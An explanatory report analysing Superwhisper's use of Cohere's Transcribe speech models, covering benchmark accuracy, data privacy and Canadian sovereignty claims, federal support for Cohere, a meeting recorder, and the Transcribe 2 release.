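Recall alone would reward an app for writing listed names everywhere. The benchmark therefore also gives an F-score, which normally combines recall with precision, the share of the listed terms in the transcript that the speaker actually said:

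$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Transcribe's F-scores were 81.3% on the earnings calls and 72.7% on the sound-alikes. If Superwhisper uses this standard formula, precision was about 99% and 77%, respectively. In the earnings calls, then, Transcribe missed many names but rarely wrote one that nobody had said. With the sound-alikes, nearly a quarter of the listed terms it wrote were wrong, which is the "prior notice" problem.

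The M4 Max results were noticeably better, at 82.4% and 77.1%. Superwhisper doesn't explain the difference, but the run names contain dates, and Parakeet's results changed too:

| Model and test run | Recall, earnings calls | Recall, sound-alike terms |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, M4, 2 August | 69.1% | 68.6% |
| Transcribe, M4 Max, 31 July | 82.4% | 77.1% |
| Parakeet V3, M4, 2 August | 54.8% | 71.4% |
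| Parakeet V3, M4 Max, 31 July | 91.5% | 65.7% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2, 31 July | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT Transcribe, 31 July | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Wispr Flow, 3 August | 63.6% | 61.4% |

The chip itself is unlikely to be the cause. A faster processor runs the same model in less time, but it shouldn't help the model recognise many more names, and Transcribe's error rate on LibriSpeech was 2.2% on both machines.

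The gap between the M4 and M4 Max scores on sound-alike terms may reflect how small the test was. The percentages fit a list of 35 terms, of which Transcribe would have got 24 right on the M4 and 27 on the M4 Max. Minor changes in the app could account for a difference of three terms.

The difference on the earnings calls is harder to dismiss. The percentages are consistent with 130 of 188 terms right in one run and 155 in the other. Parakeet improved even more, although it runs on different software, so the cause is probably something the two models share, such as how the app used the vocabulary list. The 31 July run also had slightly higher overall error rates and slightly lower precision, which is what would happen if the app had favoured the listed terms more strongly. The 2 August run might also have used a longer list, which Superwhisper warns can reduce accuracy. Superwhisper released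 no Mac update between the two dates, but it may have been testing unreleased versions.

The tests don't show which local model is better with names. In one run, Transcribe leads Parakeet on the earnings calls and trails it on the sound-alikes, and in the other run the results are reversed. Superwhisper started the Scribe v2 and GPT Transcribe runs on the earnings calls within seconds of the M4 Max run, so that run's 82.4% is probably the fairer figure to compare with theirs, though both cloud services still scored higher.

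In the first table, Transcribe's error rate rises from 8.0% on the ordinary earnings calls to 13.8% on those with vocabulary, and every other model also does worse. This doesn't necessarily mean that a vocabulary list makes transcription worse. Superwhisper describes the two sets as the same calls, but the run names suggest that the second set is Contextual Earnings-22, a dataset that Durmus and colleagues built from Earnings-22 to test custom vocabulary. Its clips probably contain more unusual names, which would make them harder to transcribe with or without a list.

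James's claim that Transcribe gets names right "the first time" is therefore too strong. Even in its better run, it missed more than one in six terms from the earnings calls and more than one in five of the sound-alikes. A user who dictates a colleague's name every day may get better results, because they can add a replacement for each recurring mistake.

### A test by another app maker

Wasper (2026), which makes another dictation app, compared Cohere's model with Parakeet and Whisper on 16 August. It isn't a neutral party, but it offers all three in its app and so has less reason to favour one. It used a MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip and 16 GB of memory, and ran each model three times on the same recordings. For short English clips, the results were:

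| Model | WER | Speed (RTFx) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 4.8% | 20.3 |
| Parakeet | 5.7% | 63.5 |
| Whisper | 7.4% | 5.3 |

As in Superwhisper's measurements, Cohere's model was the most accurate and Parakeet the fastest. At an RTFx of 20.3, Cohere's model would transcribe a ten-second dictation in about half a second, so it is also practical on a laptop several years old.

The gap in accuracy is less certain. The English test had only 27 recordings, and the ones Wasper lists are about ten seconds long. If the rest are similar, the whole test has perhaps 650 words, and Cohere's lead over Parakeet is about six words. The listed clips come from FLEURS, a collection of recordings of people reading sentences aloud, so they don't show whether Transcribe has the same trouble with spontaneous speech outside Superwhisper.

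## What "all-Canadian" and "private" mean for this product

Superwhisper presented Transcribe as Canadian and private as well as accurate. James wrote that a customer's words would be "processed on a Canadian model inside a Canadian app", with no internet connection. BetaKit reported that this would keep the data out of foreign-owned clouds.

The argument is strongest for people who dictate confidential information about others. If a doctor in Halifax dictates a patient's history using a cloud model, her clinic has to find out which companies handle the recording, which countries' laws apply to them and how long they keep it. If she uses Transcribe, no company receives the recording, and she can dictate with the Wi-Fi off. Transcription also keeps working if a cloud provider goes bankrupt or stops serving Canada. In its guide to sensitive data, Superwhisper recommends starting with Transcribe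 for such work because it is the app's most accurate local model.

The federal government has similar worries about foreign clouds. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* warns that Canadian companies store sensitive data in foreign jurisdictions and calls for infrastructure that no foreign government can restrict or withdraw.

### How US law reaches data stored in Canada

The best-known legal concern is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the law with the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court could rule.

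US law now requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country. A Canadian hospital therefore can't avoid this law by storing its data in an American company's data centre in Montréal.

Under the Act, investigators still generally need a warrant to read someone's messages or files, and a judge must first find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The legal standard for account records is lower. The Act also lets a provider challenge an order that could make it break another country's law, but only if that country has a special agreement with the United States and the customer is neither American nor living in the United States. Canada began negotiating such an agreement in 2022. Without one, a provider can still ask a court to weigh the conflict between the two countries' laws, but the outcome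 is less certain.

A Canadian company that does enough business in the United States can also fall under US jurisdiction, so moving from an American cloud to a Canadian one reduces the exposure but may not end it. Local transcription reduces it further, because a court cannot order Superwhisper to hand over a recording it never received. Canadian police with a warrant can still obtain the recording on the user's laptop.

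### Checking each layer

James's claim was that customers could run a Canadian stack "end to end". The main layers are:

| Layer | Canadian part | Foreign part |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cohere built it | Encoder design from Google and Nvidia |
| App | Toronto company | Customer contracts under Delaware law |
| Cohere's investors | Federal government, Bell, Inovia Capital | Nvidia, Schwarz Group, Prosperity7 and others |
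| Training computers | Possibly a data centre in Canada | Nvidia chips, possibly in US data centres |
| Download | None known | Hugging Face for Cohere's version, probably US hosts for Superwhisper's |
| Software that runs the model | Superwhisper's app code | Apple's MLX on Macs |
| User's device | None | Apple or a PC maker |

Superwhisper's customers contract with SuperUltra, Inc. Under Superwhisper's *Terms of Service* (2026), Delaware law governs that contract, and disputes go to Delaware courts unless local consumer law lets the customer sue at home. SuperUltra may be registered in Delaware, as many start-ups are, including some run from Canada. The terms don't prove this, because a contract can use the law of another place. If it is registered there, SuperUltra itself falls under US jurisdiction, even though it works from Toronto.

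Cohere has investors from several countries. iPhone in Canada's *Feds Sign AI Agreement with Cohere to Modernize Public Services* (2025) lists Nvidia and the venture capital firm Index Ventures among its backers. According to Dina, the German retail group Schwarz leads the October 2026 funding round and has committed US$600 million. Earlier investors include Inovia, a Montréal firm, and Prosperity7, the venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco.

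The federal government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere's C$35.7 billion valuation appears to include the new money. If so, the full investment would buy about 4.5% of the company, enough for some influence but far from control. Dina reports that Cohere committed in return to spend about US$1.2 billion on computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, and that it plans to keep its headquarters in the country.

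The merger with Aleph Alpha also complicates the "all-Canadian" label. When the companies announced it in April, Cohere said the combined firm would have its headquarters in Canada and remain Canadian-owned (Hemmadi, 2026). By September, Cohere was planning two headquarters, in Toronto and Berlin. A source told BetaKit that Cohere, the larger company, is in fact buying Aleph Alpha, which fits the promise of Canadian ownership. The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year. James could not have known the final terms in July, but the merger plan had been public for three months.

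It is also unclear where Cohere trained Transcribe. Co-founder Nick Frosst once told The Logic that the company did not train its language models in Canada because it could not get enough computing power there. It had used American infrastructure from providers such as Google. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) finalised funding of up to C$240 million for a C$725 million project to give Cohere computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. The centre was due to open that year, so Cohere could have trained Transcribe in either country. The American company CoreWeave was to run the centre, and Cohere relies on Nvidia chips.

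"All-Canadian" fairly describes the two companies that made the model and the app, but not everything they depend on. Superwhisper presented Transcribe as a Canadian alternative to Nvidia's Parakeet, but Nvidia designed Transcribe's type of encoder, supplies Cohere's chips and owns part of Cohere.

### Control over data and the origin of the parts

None of these foreign parts sends a recording abroad. A laptop designed in California can transcribe speech without sending the audio or text to anyone there. The word "sovereign" covers both where a component comes from and who controls the data, but these are separate questions. Fortune (2026) describes sovereign AI as combining local companies' own models, local infrastructure, control over data and alignment with national priorities. A product can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

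Parakeet gives users as much control over their data as Transcribe does. It is an American model, but in Superwhisper it also runs on the user's device and sends the audio nowhere, as does Whisper. Superwhisper offered this protection long before it worked with Cohere. Transcribe improved accuracy on most recordings.

Open weights also protect users against losing access, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer overnight. The copyright licence in Apache 2.0 is perpetual and irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. Cohere could remove the files from Hugging Face, change owners or put a stricter licence on its next model, but people who had already downloaded Transcribe could keep using it. Nvidia released Parakeet V3 under a Creative Commons licence that is irrevocable in the same way. The US government might be able to block new downloads of an American model, but it couldn't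 remove the copies already on Canadian computers.

Users can lose access to the app more easily than to the model. Using Transcribe in Superwhisper requires a paid plan, and Superwhisper can suspend customers who break its terms. Even a "lifetime" licence lasts only as long as Superwhisper offers the product. Someone who lost access could still download Cohere's weights and run them in another app.

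Canadian origin matters more for future models. A downloaded model does not improve by itself, and a developer based in Canada may have more reason to work on Canadian French or to answer to Canadian regulators. The federal strategy also warns that dependence on foreign models could give other countries leverage, especially over government and defence. These benefits go to the country over several years, not to the person dictating an email today. Canadian developers could also adapt Parakeet, since its licence allows it.

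### What leaves the device

What the app sends depends on the user's choice of voice model and clean-up model, according to Superwhisper's *Privacy Policy* and the company's guide to sensitive data:

| Voice model | Text clean-up | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | None | No audio or text |
| Transcribe | Local, such as S1-mini | No audio or text |
| Transcribe | Cloud | Transcript, instructions and any context needed |
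| Cloud | None or local | Recording and vocabulary words |
| Cloud | Cloud | All of the above |

The third row is the easiest to misunderstand. James wrote that Transcribe "never sends your audio anywhere", which is true, but a cloud language model still receives the words, which are usually the sensitive part for a doctor. The instructions and context may contain more information than the user dictated, and the privacy policy does not define "context".

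Vocabulary words can be sensitive too. A lawyer might add clients' names so that the app spells them correctly, and with a cloud voice model those names go to the provider along with the recording. Superwhisper promises in its guide that with a local voice model, vocabulary "never leaves your device". But according to its page on deleting accounts, modes, vocabulary and settings stay local unless the user turns on FileSync, which copies them between devices through the company's servers. FileSync does not copy recordings or transcripts, so dictation history stays on each device.

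Superwhisper's own cloud models process audio in memory and don't store it, according to the policy. The company lists three American hosting providers, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Vercel, so dictation through Superwhisper's own S1-Voice model probably passes through American-controlled infrastructure. S1-Voice is usually the default for new modes, so many customers don't start with the sovereign setup James described.

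The app reaches other companies' cloud models either through Superwhisper's server or by connecting directly to the provider with a temporary key. A direct connection would normally show the provider the user's IP address. The sensitive-data guide says Superwhisper's agreements stop providers from keeping the data or training on it, while the privacy policy says only that providers process requests "under their own terms". Both can be true, but the first is more reassuring. Customers who have their own contracts with providers can connect the app to those accounts instead. An organisation can also switch off Superwhisper's cloud models for all its members, which is safer than relying on every employee to choose the right setting.

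When the app contacts its servers, Superwhisper also records details such as a device identifier, the country, the model and the number of words, and keeps them for up to three months. The company had promised in its earlier *Privacy Policy* (2024) that it collected no usage data. An organisation's administrators can see how much members dictate, which models they use and which apps they dictate into, but not what they say. Crash reports are off by default on a Mac and on by default on Windows. If a user reports a problem with a recording, Superwhisper receives the audio and transcript and keeps them for 90 days.

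The planned link to Cohere's workplace tools would add another route for data, because looking up a fact for a dictated email would mean sending at least part of the request to wherever the customer's records are. Neither company has explained how this would work. Cohere offers to install its software on a customer's own servers, which could keep the request inside the organisation, but the text would leave the organisation if the customer used a hosted version.

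Local transcription also stops protecting the text once the app pastes it. An email dictated into Gmail with Transcribe is stored on Google's servers, where the CLOUD Act applies to it just as it would to a typed one. For most office work, the fully local setup therefore protects the recording and the draft, but not the finished message.

### Ottawa's support for Cohere

Superwhisper's announcement came during a long federal effort to support Cohere. On 19 August 2025, two ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025), the memorandum's purpose was to "explore opportunities" to use AI in the public service and to build up Canada's AI industry. It did not commit the government to a particular purchase, and Cohere released Transcribe seven months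 later.

Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* that up to 1,400 public servants would use North, Cohere's workplace platform. CanadaBuys' *PR22111* lists a one-year North contract with the same department, starting on 31 March 2026 and worth C$965,790, or about C$690 per person if it covers all 1,400. The government awarded the contract without competition, which may be a sensible way to try out a domestic supplier but gives taxpayers no direct evidence that North was the best choice.

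Neither the agreement nor the contract shows that the government has approved Superwhisper or adopted Transcribe.

### The 60% goal

James called sovereign tools "a key way" to raise Canadian business adoption of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Both figures appear in the national strategy. The 12% comes from Statistics Canada and is the share of businesses that used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, so it was about a year old when James wrote "today". Statistics Canada also found that 14.5% planned to use AI by mid-2026. If they did, adoption would have to rise by about 5.7 percentage points a year to reach 60% by 2034, more than double the 2.5-point increase implied by those plans.

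On 1 June, shortly before the final version, *Draft AI strategy targets major boost to business adoption and public education* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that the government wanted half of firms to use AI by 2030. The final target is slightly higher but gives firms four more years. It also refers to businesses that have "adopted AI tools", which is looser than using AI to produce goods or services. An accounting firm whose staff dictate emails might count as having adopted AI tools but not as using AI to produce its services.

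The strategy does not say that Canadian-made tools will produce this growth. Its main measures for smaller businesses include a C$500 million financing programme and another C$500 million for regional AI support. Among businesses that don't use AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they don't see how it would benefit what they sell. For those firms, where an app is made doesn't matter. Dictation might still help them, because its benefit is easy to understand and trying it takes only a few minutes.

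Trust offers better support for James's argument. The strategy cites a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems, and argues that people won't adopt AI until they trust it. It also recommends open-source AI for organisations that need to run it on their own premises for privacy or security. Transcribe suits that purpose, even though its training data and code are private. But the same argument supports other local models with open weights, including Parakeet.

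### The dispute over sovereign AI

Supporters of sovereign AI worry about what happens if Canada has no major AI developer of its own. At the announcement of the Cohere investment, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that a few companies in a few countries control the most powerful systems. According to the strategy, nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up headquartered abroad. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that AI minister Evan Solomon defends public stakes in AI companies as part of a plan to keep them in the country. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) describes the stake as a big step toward digital sovereignty.

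The government is taking a large risk on one company with money that could instead pay for public computing power or help many smaller firms. Some of that money may also go to foreign suppliers, since Cohere needs Nvidia's chips. A shareholding of a few per cent can't guarantee that a company stays Canadian if most of its other owners want to sell. Cohere's political access is also a concern, since it spent about $1 million on lobbying in Canada, the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom between 2023 and mid-2025, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*.

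The government accepts part of this criticism and admits that nearly all AI chips are made abroad. Its "build-partner-buy" strategy is to build key technology in Canada where possible and otherwise rely on allies or existing products. By that standard, a Canadian model on an American laptop is a reasonable compromise.

Choosing a Canadian product can mean accepting one that is weaker or more expensive, but in local dictation the disadvantage is small. A firm could choose Transcribe for its average accuracy alone, despite its weaknesses in speed and spontaneous speech, and get the Canadian origin as a bonus. James's claim about adoption needs different evidence, and neither company has named a business that had avoided AI dictation and started using it because the model was Canadian.

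## October to December 2026: A meeting recorder and a second model

On 15 October 2026 Superwhisper and Cohere announced their second joint feature, a meeting recorder. Transcribe writes the transcript, then Tiny Aya, a small Cohere language model that supports more than 70 languages, writes a summary and a list of action items. According to BetaKit's *Superwhisper, Cohere partner on meeting recorder for enterprise clients* (2026), both models can run on the user's device, in which case Superwhisper stores none of the data.

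Superwhisper could already record meetings, but James told BetaKit that the setting was hard to find and that mostly technical users had found it. Superwhisper's *meeting transcription* suggested that users dictate a short recap after the call and have a language model turn it into notes. Tiny Aya works from the transcript instead, so it can include a task that the user has forgotten. Its 70 languages are of limited use here because Transcribe has to produce the text first and handles only 14.

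James called the recorder "our biggest swing at a full-company suite of products". *tl;dr Of SuperWhisper*, an undated review by tl;dv, which makes competing meeting software, describes the app as a personal dictation tool that can also record meetings, not a platform for teams. tl;dv has an interest in that distinction, but James more or less accepted it by presenting the recorder as a way to reach whole companies.

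### Recording without a bot

Many meeting assistants join a video call as an extra participant, usually called a bot, which receives the call's audio and sends it to a server. Superwhisper's recorder doesn't use a bot. James said the team finds bots "invasive".

A meeting recorder without a bot takes the sound from the user's own computer. Kleoth, an open-source Mac app of this kind, records the user through the microphone and everyone else on the call through the system audio. It works with any meeting software because all it needs from the call is the sound the computer is already playing.

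BetaKit named Granola and Otter as the competitors. Otter's cloud service joins meetings, transcribes them live and labels the speakers. Superwhisper's own comparison recommends Otter to anyone who wants a live bot. Cohere had been open in the spring to working with companies like Granola, and by October it was supplying Superwhisper, a Granola rival. Fellow, a Canadian company with more than 5,000 customers, also records without a bot. Superwhisper is more unusual in running the whole process on the user's device, since most of these services rely on the cloud.

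Two cases involving Otter show why that might appeal to a company's lawyers. A proposed class action, which NPR reported in August 2025, alleges that Otter deceptively recorded and stored private conversations. In the other case, an AI bot recorded a doctors' meeting at an Ontario hospital, and dozens of people received sensitive patient data by mistake.

Local processing helps with the storage problem in the lawsuit, because a company can't keep a recording it never receives. It helps less with consent, because other people on a call can see a bot in the list of participants but not a recorder on someone's laptop. The user therefore has to tell them. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Cohere Transcribe 2* that a company using local transcription still needs a legal basis for the recording and the consent of the people in it.

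The hospital case was about who received the notes. A bot can attend from a calendar invitation even if its owner is absent, while a laptop can only record a meeting that is playing on it or taking place around it. Recording on a laptop therefore makes some accidents less likely, but the user can email the summary to the wrong list as easily as any other document.

### Why meetings are harder than dictation

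A person dictating speaks into a nearby microphone for a few seconds, but people in a meeting interrupt and talk over each other. Transcribe's decoder writes a single sequence of text, so when two people speak at once, it has to leave one out or mix their words together.

Distance makes a large difference too. The March model got 8.15% of words wrong on the leaderboard's headset recordings of the AMI meetings, and 16.02% on CHiME-6, a set of dinner-party conversations recorded by microphones across the room. The conversations also differ, so distance doesn't account for the whole gap. A half-hour meeting might contain 4,500 words. At those rates, the transcript would have about 370 mistakes with headsets and 720 with a distant microphone.

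A video call is closer to the first figure, since each person usually sits near their own microphone, while a meeting of several people around a table with one laptop is closer to the second.

Transcribe's standard software handles at most 35 seconds of audio at a time, so an hour-long meeting becomes more than 100 pieces. The model transcribes each piece separately and may spell the same client's name differently from one to the next. Long recordings also contain more pauses, where the March model tends to invent words. A user might notice an invented phrase in a dictated email before sending it, but few people read an hour-long transcript closely, and Tiny Aya could include an invented sentence in the summary.

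### How an app can label speakers

The March model does not record who spoke, and action items depend on that. If someone says "I'll send the contract on Friday", Tiny Aya cannot assign the task to the right person from the transcript alone.

An app that records the microphone and the system audio on separate tracks can distinguish the user, who is on the microphone track, from everyone else. That is enough to tell the speakers apart in a call between two people. In a call with five people, four of them share the system audio track, and the app needs a diarization model to separate them.

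A typical diarization system first finds the stretches that contain speech. A small network then converts each second or two of speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice. Pitch and tone affect these numbers much more than the words do, so two stretches from the same person produce similar lists. The system groups similar lists and treats each group as one speaker. The groups don't come with names, so the user or the app has to replace "Speaker 2" with "Priya".

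Newer systems use one network for the whole task. Brown University (2026) switched its transcription service to an Nvidia model of this kind in October and reported that it was faster and more accurate.

The app then has to match the speakers to the words. If the speech model gives a start time $s$ and an end time $e$ for each word, the app can assign the word to the speaker whose turns $T_k$ overlap it most:

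$$\text{speaker} = \underset{k}{\arg\max}\ \text{overlap}\left([s, e],\, T_k\right)$$

Suppose the word "Friday" runs from 12.4 to 12.8 seconds. Priya stops talking at 12.5 seconds and Marc starts at the same moment. The word overlaps Priya's turn by 0.1 seconds and Marc's by 0.3, so the app assigns it to Marc. If the timestamps were 0.3 seconds too early, the app would assign it to Priya, and the deadline might be attributed to her too.

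The March model has no word timestamps. An app can work around this by finding the speakers first, cutting the recording wherever the speaker changes, and transcribing each turn separately. However, short turns such as "yes, fine" give the model little context. Another option is to retrain the model, as the Danish company syv.ai did for *cohere transcribe diarize*, an English version of the March model that writes speaker labels and timestamps along with the text.

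Superwhisper has not explained which method it uses to separate speakers. It says version 3.5.0, released on 27 November, added a timeline with speaker avatars to the list of meetings, so the app does separate speakers in some way.

### Transcribe 2 and Nano

Cohere released Transcribe 2 on 7 December 2026, along with a smaller version, Transcribe 2 Nano. The larger model has 2 billion parameters, like its predecessor, and Nano has 450 million. Both are released under the Apache 2.0 licence and cover the same 14 languages as the March model. Cohere says they outperform its separate Arabic model, so Arabic speakers no longer need a different download.

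Superwhisper was one of the apps Cohere named on the day of release. Cohere described it as a dictation app. The meeting recorder may still use the March model.

The basic design has changed little. Local Model Watch's *Cohere Transcribe 2 (2B/450M) 音声認識モデル* (2026) describes a Fast Conformer encoder and a light transformer decoder, as in March. The visible addition is a pair of timestamp heads, which are small sets of extra layers that use the network's internal numbers to produce the timing of words. These heads would not by themselves make the text more accurate, so most of the improvement probably comes from the training, the data or changes inside the encoder or decoder.

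Cohere also changed how the encoder runs on a server, using what it calls a "packed-frame" path. Servers normally process many clips together and pad the short ones to the length of the longest. If a 5-second clip is processed with a 35-second one, the encoder does 70 seconds' worth of work for 40 seconds of sound. The packed-frame path puts the frames of actual audio side by side and skips the padding.

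*Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor, Transcribe 2 reaches an RTFx of more than 8,700 and Nano more than 20,000. With timestamps on and 128 long recordings processed at once, the figures fall to about 3,970 and 6,115. Nano is therefore 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as Transcribe 2, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

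None of these figures can be compared with the March model's 525, which was measured on a different processor with different software. They are also a poor guide to how a laptop would perform on a single dictation, because there are no other clips to pack with it.

The full downloads are about 4.3 gigabytes and 930 megabytes, consistent with 16 bits per parameter. If Superwhisper compressed Nano to 4 bits, as it did with the March model, the file would probably be about 300 megabytes, smaller than Parakeet V3.

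### What the new features fix

The March model could not timestamp words. Transcribe 2 returns a transcript with a start and end time for every word, in steps of 10 milliseconds. Someone could use these times to search an hour-long recording for "budget" and jump to the moment a colleague said it. If the encoder still produces a frame every 80 milliseconds, the heads must also estimate where within a frame each word begins.

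The model can also perform forced alignment, which finds where each word of an existing text occurs in the recording. This is useful after someone has corrected a transcript by hand. Cohere has formally tested the timestamps' precision only in English, French and Dutch, so someone subtitling Japanese speech should check them first.

Transcribe 2 also detects the language itself, though an app can still set it. The March model needed the language in advance, and Superwhisper built its own detection around it in August. Local Model Watch reports that the new model also handles dialects and mixed languages accurately in clips of at least four seconds. Many dictations are shorter, such as a two-second "merci, à demain". For these, it would be sensible for the app to use the language the user chose last.

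Developers can now choose between a verbatim transcript, which keeps "um" and repeated words, and a clean one, which removes them. Verbatim is the default. For dictation, the clean transcript may make a second model unnecessary in simple cases. If a speaker gives the wrong meeting time and then corrects it, a language model is still needed to leave only the right time in the text. Verbatim is the better choice for quotations and legal records.

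This choice could also help explain the March model's 18.5% error rate on spontaneous speech in Superwhisper's test. If that model was dropping hesitations that the reference transcript included, Transcribe 2 should do much better in verbatim mode than in clean mode. Switching modes would make less difference if the errors were wrong or invented words.

The largest change is in how the models handle silence. In HushBench, which tests whether models invent text when nobody is speaking, Transcribe 2 did so in 0.00% of cases and Nano in 0.61%. Cornelißen reports that the March model did so in almost half, which helps explain why Superwhisper had to remove silence before transcribing. Cohere ran the test itself, and it covers only audio without speech, so a model can pass it and still insert a plausible wrong phrase into a real sentence.

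Neither new model labels speakers, so a meeting recorder still needs a separate diarization model, but the timestamps make it easier to match that model's output to the words. The new models don't accept a list of names or specialist terms, so Superwhisper still needs its vocabulary wrapper to transcribe a colleague's name, such as Priya, correctly.

They also cannot show words live without other software. Cohere's server software cuts the incoming sound at pauses and transcribes each segment. The programmer Simon Willison built a similar web app that runs on a MacBook. It repeatedly transcribes what has been said since the last pause, until the next pause.

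### How much more accurate they are

The main English results are in GeekRadar's *Cohere’s Transcribe 2 Nano keeps word timestamps* (2026). All are word error rates:

| Test | Transcribe 2 | Transcribe 2 Nano | March model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven English sets | 4.39% | 5.22% | 6.26% |
| CHiME-6, distant microphones | 13.26% | 14.92% | 16.02% |

On the English average, Transcribe 2 makes 30% fewer mistakes than the March model, which led the leaderboard that month. Nano makes 17% fewer, with less than a quarter of the March model's parameters.

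The gains are smaller when the microphone is across the room, at 17% and 7%. At that distance, Transcribe 2 would still make about 600 mistakes in the half-hour meeting. The transcript would be good enough for finding a topic in the recording, but not for settling an argument about what someone promised.

Nano, the smaller of the two new models, makes 19% more mistakes than Transcribe 2 on the English average and 13% more on CHiME-6, so its relative disadvantage is no larger when the speaker is far away. GeekRadar points out that the gap between their error rates doubles on CHiME-6, from 0.83 to 1.66 percentage points, but both models make more mistakes on that test.

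The first users had mixed results. In a Hacker News discussion summarised by Local Model Watch, people who ran the models on MacBooks were pleased, especially with Nano. One found that it recognised "C++", which a Parakeet model had struggled with, and wrote "Gödel" with its umlaut. Another user tested Transcribe 2 on police and fire-service radio and got an error rate of about 10%, roughly twice that of Whisper Large v3. A third, whose specialised task needed quick responses, also saw less benefit over Whisper than the benchmarks had suggested. These are individual reports on private recordings, but radio is a plausible weak point because it cuts out many of the frequencies a model normally relies on.

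### Why the March model's figure rose from 5.42% to 6.26%

The March model did not get worse. Its parameters are the same, and the tests behind the average have changed. By July, the leaderboard had dropped TED-LIUM, which left seven English sets. That is also the number in Cohere's December average. But removing TED-LIUM alone doesn't produce 6.26%:

| English sets | March model's average |
|---|---|
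| Original eight | 5.42% |
| Seven, without TED-LIUM | 5.84% |
| Seven, without LibriSpeech clean | 6.02% |
| Seven sets used in December | 6.26% |

LibriSpeech clean was the model's easiest set, so 6.02% is the highest average that dropping any one set can give. The totals make this plainer. Seven scores that average 6.26% add up to more than all eight original scores:

$$7 \times 6.26 = 43.8 \qquad\qquad 8 \times 5.42 = 43.4$$

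At least one remaining score must therefore have gone up, or a harder set must have replaced one of the originals. A replacement is more likely, because the new scoring of compound words would have lowered the average. For example, if TED-LIUM was dropped and a new set replaced LibriSpeech clean, an error rate of about 4.2% on the new set would bring the average to 6.26%.

Because of this change, old and new figures can't be compared directly. Nano is a full percentage point ahead of the March model on the same recordings, though its 5.22% is only slightly below the March headline of 5.42%. MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B, which reported 4.87% in the summer, made 17% fewer mistakes than the March model at the time. Transcribe 2, at 4.39%, makes 30% fewer on a test that seems to be harder. This supports Cohere's claim to have the most accurate open model.

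### The rivals of autumn 2026

Transcribe 2 was third overall on the English leaderboard, behind two closed services. Cornelißen gives Cohere's comparison for European languages, as word error rates:

| Model | German | Average of six languages | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | 1.99% | 2.45% | No |
| Transcribe 2 | 2.07% | 2.55% | Yes |
| Mistral Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 1.88% | 2.61% | No |
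| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.42% | 2.79% | No |
| Transcribe 2 Nano | 3.42% | 3.77% | Yes |
| Whisper Large v3 | 4.02% | 4.50% | Yes |

The top three are within 0.16 points of each other, a difference of about one or two words in a thousand. In the spring, the March model trailed ElevenLabs by more than a point in a similar ranking of five languages. A user who needs only the text gives up very little accuracy by choosing an open model.

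The closed services still offer features that a meeting recorder needs and Cohere's models lack. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) introduced a model on 3 September that labels speakers, accepts lists of specialist terms and covers 60 languages. Version 2.5, released in December, has a slightly lower error rate on German recordings of people reading aloud (2.31% against 2.45%). Voxtral 3 also labels speakers.

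Microsoft charged an introductory price of $0.10 per hour of audio until the end of the year, so transcribing ten hours of meetings a week would cost a dollar. At that price, saving money is a weak reason to transcribe locally. The main reasons to use Cohere's models are that the recording stays on the device and transcription works offline.

Other developers were also releasing open models. Nvidia (2026) introduced Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe on 28 October and described it as a multilingual model that users can prompt and adapt. If its prompts can include names, it has an advantage over Transcribe 2 for dictation. In November, Local Model Watch listed GigaAM-Multilingual-v2, with 776 million parameters and 21 languages, and Rumble-2-Flash, with 509 million parameters and 45 languages. IBM's Granite Speech had reached version 5.0, with an edition that runs in a web browser. Nano is smaller than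 GigaAM, Rumble and Granite Speech, but it supports 14 languages, fewer than GigaAM or Rumble.

### Which model new users get

No Cohere model is known to be the default in Superwhisper. The last default local download that the company named was Parakeet, in July.

New modes usually start with the cloud model S1-Voice. BetaKit reports that S1, the small model that cleans up transcripts, appears as a default at sign-up, but S1 doesn't recognise speech, so it doesn't replace Parakeet or Transcribe.

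Nano would be a reasonable candidate for the default download. It is smaller than Parakeet V3 and probably more accurate, since it beats the March model in English. But it covers no more languages than the March model, so the reason James gave in July for keeping Parakeet still applies.
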